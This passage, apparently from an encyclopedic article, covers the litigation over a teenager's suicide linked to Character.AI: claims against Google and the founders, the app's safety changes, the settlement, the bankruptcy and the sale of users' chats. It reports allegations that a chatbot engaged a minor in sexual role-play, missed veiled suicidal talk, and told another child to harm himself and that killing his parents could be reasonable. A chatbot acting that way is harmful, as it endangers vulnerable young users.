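Aiding and abetting requires an underlying wrong, actual knowledge of it, and substantial help in committing it. Garcia alleged that the underlying wrong was Character Technologies' distribution of a defective product. Google argued that nobody can aid and abet a strict-liability wrong, because the main wrongdoer need not know of the defect. Conway disagreed, reasoning that the helper's knowledge is a separate requirement that a plaintiff can still prove.

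Actual knowledge is difficult to prove, because it is not enough that the helper ignored warning signs or should have known. Conway inferred it from Google's internal research into the dangers of its models. Employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. She compared this with a case in which a bank's investigator had examined a fraudster's accounts and found unusual activity.

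Goldman objected that Google might have believed by launch that it or Character Technologies had dealt with the problem. Conway could not consider such evidence on a motion to dismiss, but Goldman thought it might change the result at summary judgment. The comparison with the bank is also imperfect because the bank's investigator had looked at the accounts involved in the fraud, while Google's employees had studied LaMDA. Their warnings show that Google knew of a defect in Character.AI only if the two models shared the defect and Google knew they did.

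Garcia had some more specific evidence to pursue. In September 2025 her lawyers pointed out that Shazeer had co-authored a 2022 paper on LaMDA that discussed safeguards against harmful suggestions. Former employees' accounts that an earlier Google chatbot struggled with indirect talk of suicide would have been even more useful, because they describe almost exactly what allegedly went wrong in Sewell's last chat. Garcia would still have needed to show that Google knew the problem persisted in the startup's app.

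Google relied on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) to argue that it had not given substantial help. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for an attack by the terrorist group ISIS, which had used their platforms as any member of the public could. Conway thought Google's cloud services were different because Google offered them only to sophisticated customers and tailored them to the startup's needs. Those are also allegations, and Goldman thought the facts might look different once Google could present evidence.

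Conway dismissed the claims against Alphabet, which Garcia had agreed to drop, without prejudice. That left Garcia free to sue it again.

### The founders and the Florida court

Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and worked on its search engine's spell checker, among other things, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. In 2017 he co-authored the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. He and De Freitas had no business or home in Florida, so Garcia had to show that the Florida court had jurisdiction over them before it could decide whether they were personally liable.

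Garcia conceded that the usual grounds, Florida's statute on out-of-state defendants and the constitutional guarantee of due process, did not give the court jurisdiction over the founders. Instead she argued that the founders were the company's alter ego, so that its dealings with Florida counted as theirs. This requires showing that the founders dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used the corporate form fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that this misuse injured the plaintiff.

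Garcia never used the phrase "alter ego" in her complaint, but Conway found allegations that "conceivably could support" the theory, including that the founders had personally coded much of the model. Garcia also claimed they had formed the company to get around Google's safety rules, then returned to Google and left a shell behind. The founders said they had not addressed the theory in their sworn statements because they had not realised she was relying on it.

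Conway therefore denied their motions without prejudice and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on jurisdiction, after which the founders could try again. She left open whether the court had jurisdiction over them, writing elsewhere in the order "if the Court has jurisdiction". The Tech Justice Law Project went further than she did when it described the ruling as a finding that the founders were subject to the court's jurisdiction because of their personal involvement.

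MLex's *Character.AI co-founders argue they don't belong in Florida lawsuit over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that both founders renewed the objection in separate motions on 19 August 2025. Shazeer argued that the theory works only when the company itself is based in Florida. Character Technologies was a Delaware corporation with its main office in California. He also said the company had its own board, accountants and offices, and had raised about $193 million from investors. By his account, he became a minority shareholder in March 2023, just before Sewell started using the app.

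Garcia's lawyers answered that Shazeer was the chief executive, sole director and majority shareholder, and that he ran the company as his own instrument. They cited *United States v. Mortgage Investors Corp.* (2021), in which the Eleventh Circuit attributed an out-of-state company's contacts to its shareholder. They also argued that an executive who personally directs a wrong at people in Florida can be sued there even if the company is entirely separate from him.

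The simpler theory looks more promising than the alter-ego theory, which requires misuse of the corporate form. Building a dangerous product through a genuine company is not obviously such misuse. Google's safety rules were one employer's policies, which former employees no longer had to follow. Garcia's lawyers also offered one of Sewell's last messages as evidence of causation. The message might help link the app to his death, but it does little to show whether misuse of a corporation caused it.

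In December 2025, Garcia was still arguing that one of the founders should remain in the case (Capriel, 2025, *Character.AI Exec Can't Exit Teen's Suicide Suit, Mom Argues*). Law360's timeline of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, lists no ruling on the renewed motions before the settlement a month later. The Kentucky Attorney General separately sued the company and both founders personally in January 2026.

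By then Shazeer was one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's main AI model, and De Freitas was a research scientist at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Shazeer left to join OpenAI in June 2026 (Quartz, 2026), less than two years after the deal that brought him back to Google.

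## The company's responses, the settlement and the bankruptcy

On 23 October 2024, three months before it asked the court to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit, Character Technologies responded publicly in a post on X, saying it was "heartbroken by the tragic loss of one of our users". Over the next 13 months it changed the app several times, and eventually stopped teenagers from chatting freely with its characters.

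### Changes to the app

The message on X linked to a blog post about new safety features, but the post did not mention Sewell's case, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. An article republished by Senator Welch's office describes one of the features, a pop-up that refers users to a suicide prevention hotline when they mention suicide or self-harm. On the same day, James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media (2024), a group that reviews media for families, said that without guardrails, chatbot companions could severely harm young people.

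The pop-up dealt with messages that were easier to detect. If it depended on explicit words, it probably would not have appeared in response to Sewell's last messages about coming home.

In November the company published a "roadmap" for a safer app, its second safety update in less than a month. Harrison Dupré, a reporter at the technology site Futurism, wrote that the update followed several revelations about gaps in the company's moderation, including characters with themes of suicide and paedophilia.

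In December, within days of a lawsuit by two Texas families, the company introduced a separate model for users under 18, built to avoid romantic or suggestive exchanges. The minimum age for an account was 13, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. Gülen (2024) reported in *Character.AI makes long-delayed safety updates after tragic allegations* that parents still could not see how their children used the app, and that Ruoti, the head of trust and safety, said the company was working on parental controls.

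The teen model addressed the sexual role-play that Garcia had alleged. But the company did not announce its new age-checking system until October 2025, so before then the model probably did little for teenagers who lied about their age.

Character.AI launched Parental Insights, a tool for parents, on 25 March 2025. It sent them a weekly email with their child's average daily time on the app, the characters the child talked to most and the time spent with each. The email did not include the chats, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). Futurism called the tool "absurdly easy for teens to bypass", because the teenager had to switch it on and enter the parent's email address.

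Even a report that left out the content of his chats could have alerted Sewell's parents and therapist to the hours he spent with the Daenerys chatbot. But his parents would have received it only if Sewell had signed them up.

The company announced its largest change on 29 October 2025, when it said that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, they would be limited to two hours of chat a day at first, and less as the date approached. They could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company was also introducing a system to estimate or verify users' ages. About 10% of its 20 million users were under 18, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

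The company explained the ban by saying that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Garcia's design claims raised much the same issue, but the company did not concede them. A federal rule of evidence generally stops plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, so the ban might not have helped her much at trial.

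Garcia's lawyers disagreed about how much credit the company deserved. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, said that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen a company take responsibility this way. Jain called the ban a good first step but said that age limits should have been there from the start, and that the design could manipulate adults too. Garcia said that the age checks were meaningless unless the company explained how they would work. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported these reactions.

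Jain also told Fortune that the company had not addressed how suddenly losing access might affect young people who were emotionally dependent on the characters. Garcia had come to believe that her son was grieving for Daenerys after his parents took his phone. The falling daily limit gave users a few weeks to adjust, but it did not provide support for coping with the loss.

In 2026 the company announced further measures for users of all ages, including closer monitoring of conversations, more help for users who express thoughts of self-harm, and a way to block other users (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

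### The settlement

Kathleen Farley of the trade group Chamber of Progress predicted in October 2025 that the ban would not end the lawsuits, because it could not undo what had already happened. On 7 January 2026, all the parties in Garcia's case told the court that they had reached a settlement in principle through mediation, though they still had to complete the agreement.

Conway dismissed the case the same day. The parties had 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Garcia could have asked to resume her lawsuit if the deal had collapsed in that time.

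Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle other families' cases at the same time. Law360 reported that the suits concerned injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers. Two families had sued in Texas in December 2024, in a case involving children aged 11 and 17. According to their complaint, a chatbot told one of the children to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The parents of a 13-year-old had sued in Colorado in September 2025, and another family had sued in New York.

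In February 2026 an Orlando law firm asked the federal court for a share of the pending settlement as legal fees and complained that nobody had told it about the deal. A former attorney called the firm's claims "baseless", and the judge ordered the firm to produce documents to support them, as Law360 reported.

Moen (2026) describes the remaining steps in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a summary of court records published on the website of an app called Veisund, not by an established news outlet. Moen cites a notice in the New York case that describes a "global settlement" between the same defendants and "numerous claimants". A California probate court approved the settlement in July 2026, and a referee approved each individual settlement on 11 October. Courts commonly review settlements of children's claims to check that they are fair to the child.

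On 15 October Garcia and Sewell's father filed a notice dismissing their case with prejudice, which bars them from bringing the same claims again. They said they had received all the court approvals they needed. The Texas case ended the same way on 21 October. Reports in January had counted four other family suits in the deal, but Moen lists three that ended in October along with Garcia's.

The phrase "numerous claimants" suggests that the settlement may also have covered families who never filed a public lawsuit. The terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the families received, how the defendants divided the cost, or whether anyone had paid before Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. A bankruptcy filing halts most private lawsuits against a company and leaves people with unpaid claims to compete with its other creditors. Google's part of the settlement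 would not have carried the same risk.

No court found any of the defendants liable. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlement is weak evidence about whether Garcia's allegations were true.

### Kentucky's suit and proposed laws

The settlement did not bind state governments. On 8 January 2026, the day after the parties announced the settlement, Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman sued Character Technologies, alleging that it had preyed on children and led them to harm themselves. The suit was the first by a state over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Kentucky is seeking a permanent court order, civil penalties and the company's profits from the alleged wrongdoing. Bankruptcy does not normally stop a state from suing to enforce its consumer laws,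 but it restricts how the state can collect any money it wins.

Garcia's influence on legislation is harder to judge. Six weeks after she testified to the Senate subcommittee, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. In California, state senator Steve Padilla introduced a chatbot safety bill and said that "the stories are mounting of what can go wrong", according to aggregoctt's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. He was referring to several cases, including Sewell's. Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law credit her lawsuit and advocacy with starting a reckoning in legislatures. The timing makes some influence plausible, but other families' cases were reaching lawmakers in the same period.

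### The bankruptcy and the auction

Character Technologies filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said its board had reviewed the alternatives and chosen a sale. It hoped a buyer would keep the app running, and otherwise planned to shut it down.

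Garcia's case was at most one of several causes of the bankruptcy. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) pointed out that the company also had serious trouble earning revenue. Garcia's complaint put subscription income far below running costs in 2024, before any of the lawsuits could have affected the business. The company then lost its founders to Google and ended open-ended chat for about a tenth of its users. Its legal difficulties also included other families' suits, Kentucky's suit and investigations by other states.

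Disney made the first bid, offering $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims that the company owned. This was a "stalking horse" bid, which sets a minimum for other bidders to beat. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) lists a services agreement between the two companies from 18 September, before the bankruptcy. Because Disney's licence was non-exclusive, someone else could still buy the app.

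The company wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. In bankruptcy, this generally means that a buyer gets the business without the seller's debts and lawsuits, while creditors seek payment from the sale proceeds. Buyers pay more on those terms, but people who say the old company harmed them usually cannot bring those claims against the new owner.

On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as first bidder for the app. The bidder offered $10 million in cash, agreed to take on some of the company's liabilities, and would receive $350,000 if the company sold to someone else. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the company asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential, arguing that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment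 strategy. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) later identified the bidder's owner as Octave Fund I, a venture fund managed by the New York firm Octave Advisors.

The company announced the results of the auction on 2 December. Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid that the company valued at over $32 million. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That was more than double the original cash offer. Disney won its licence and the legal claims for $20 million. The two bids total a little over $52 million, about a quarter of the $193 million that Shazeer said the company had raised from investors.

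### The dispute over users' chats

State attorneys general had objected to the sale from the start because users had told the app so much about themselves. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia proposed nine conditions for anyone who acquired the app and its data. The judge indicated at a hearing on 30 October that he would overrule objections to the auction rules, and he approved the rules on 4 November. The next day the company filed a standard contract for bidders that contained none of the nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). A court could still impose such conditions when it approved a sale.

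On 23 November a coalition of 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, filed a more detailed objection. The planned sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL CHALLENGES PLAN TO AUCTION OFF CHARACTER.AI USERS' PRIVATE CHATS* (2026), the chats included sexual conversations and exchanges with "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicide. The company stored each chat with the user's profile and internet address, plus a risk score if it had flagged the user.

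The coalition mainly objected that the contract put almost no limits on the buyer, which could ignore the existing privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data, and resell the chats. Yet the company had told users in that policy that it did not sell their personal information for money. The attorneys general were also suspicious of the buyer because the only employee the contract required it to hire was the company's top lawyer, although the company had told the court that it had no ties to the bidder.

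The states asked the court to reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, refuse its $350,000 fee, and keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. Oregon's justice department said the states had separately objected to the Disney licence (Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*).

The company answered in its auction announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer, and said the data would go with the app so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said Smirks and Pangs would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them.

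This only partly meets the coalition's most pressing demand. The attorneys general wanted to protect chats that people wrote as minors, whatever their age now. The company's promise covers only "under-18 users", and someone who confided in a character at 16 in 2024 is an adult by the end of 2026. The promise also depends on the company knowing who is under 18, and it doesn't cover adults who discussed suicide or their health. The company didn't explain in the announcement what it would do with the minors' data it kept.

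The company said in a press release that the buyer was committed to its existing safety and privacy standards. The states wanted a condition in a court order, and a press release commitment is much weaker than that. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete them around 31 December if the judge approves.
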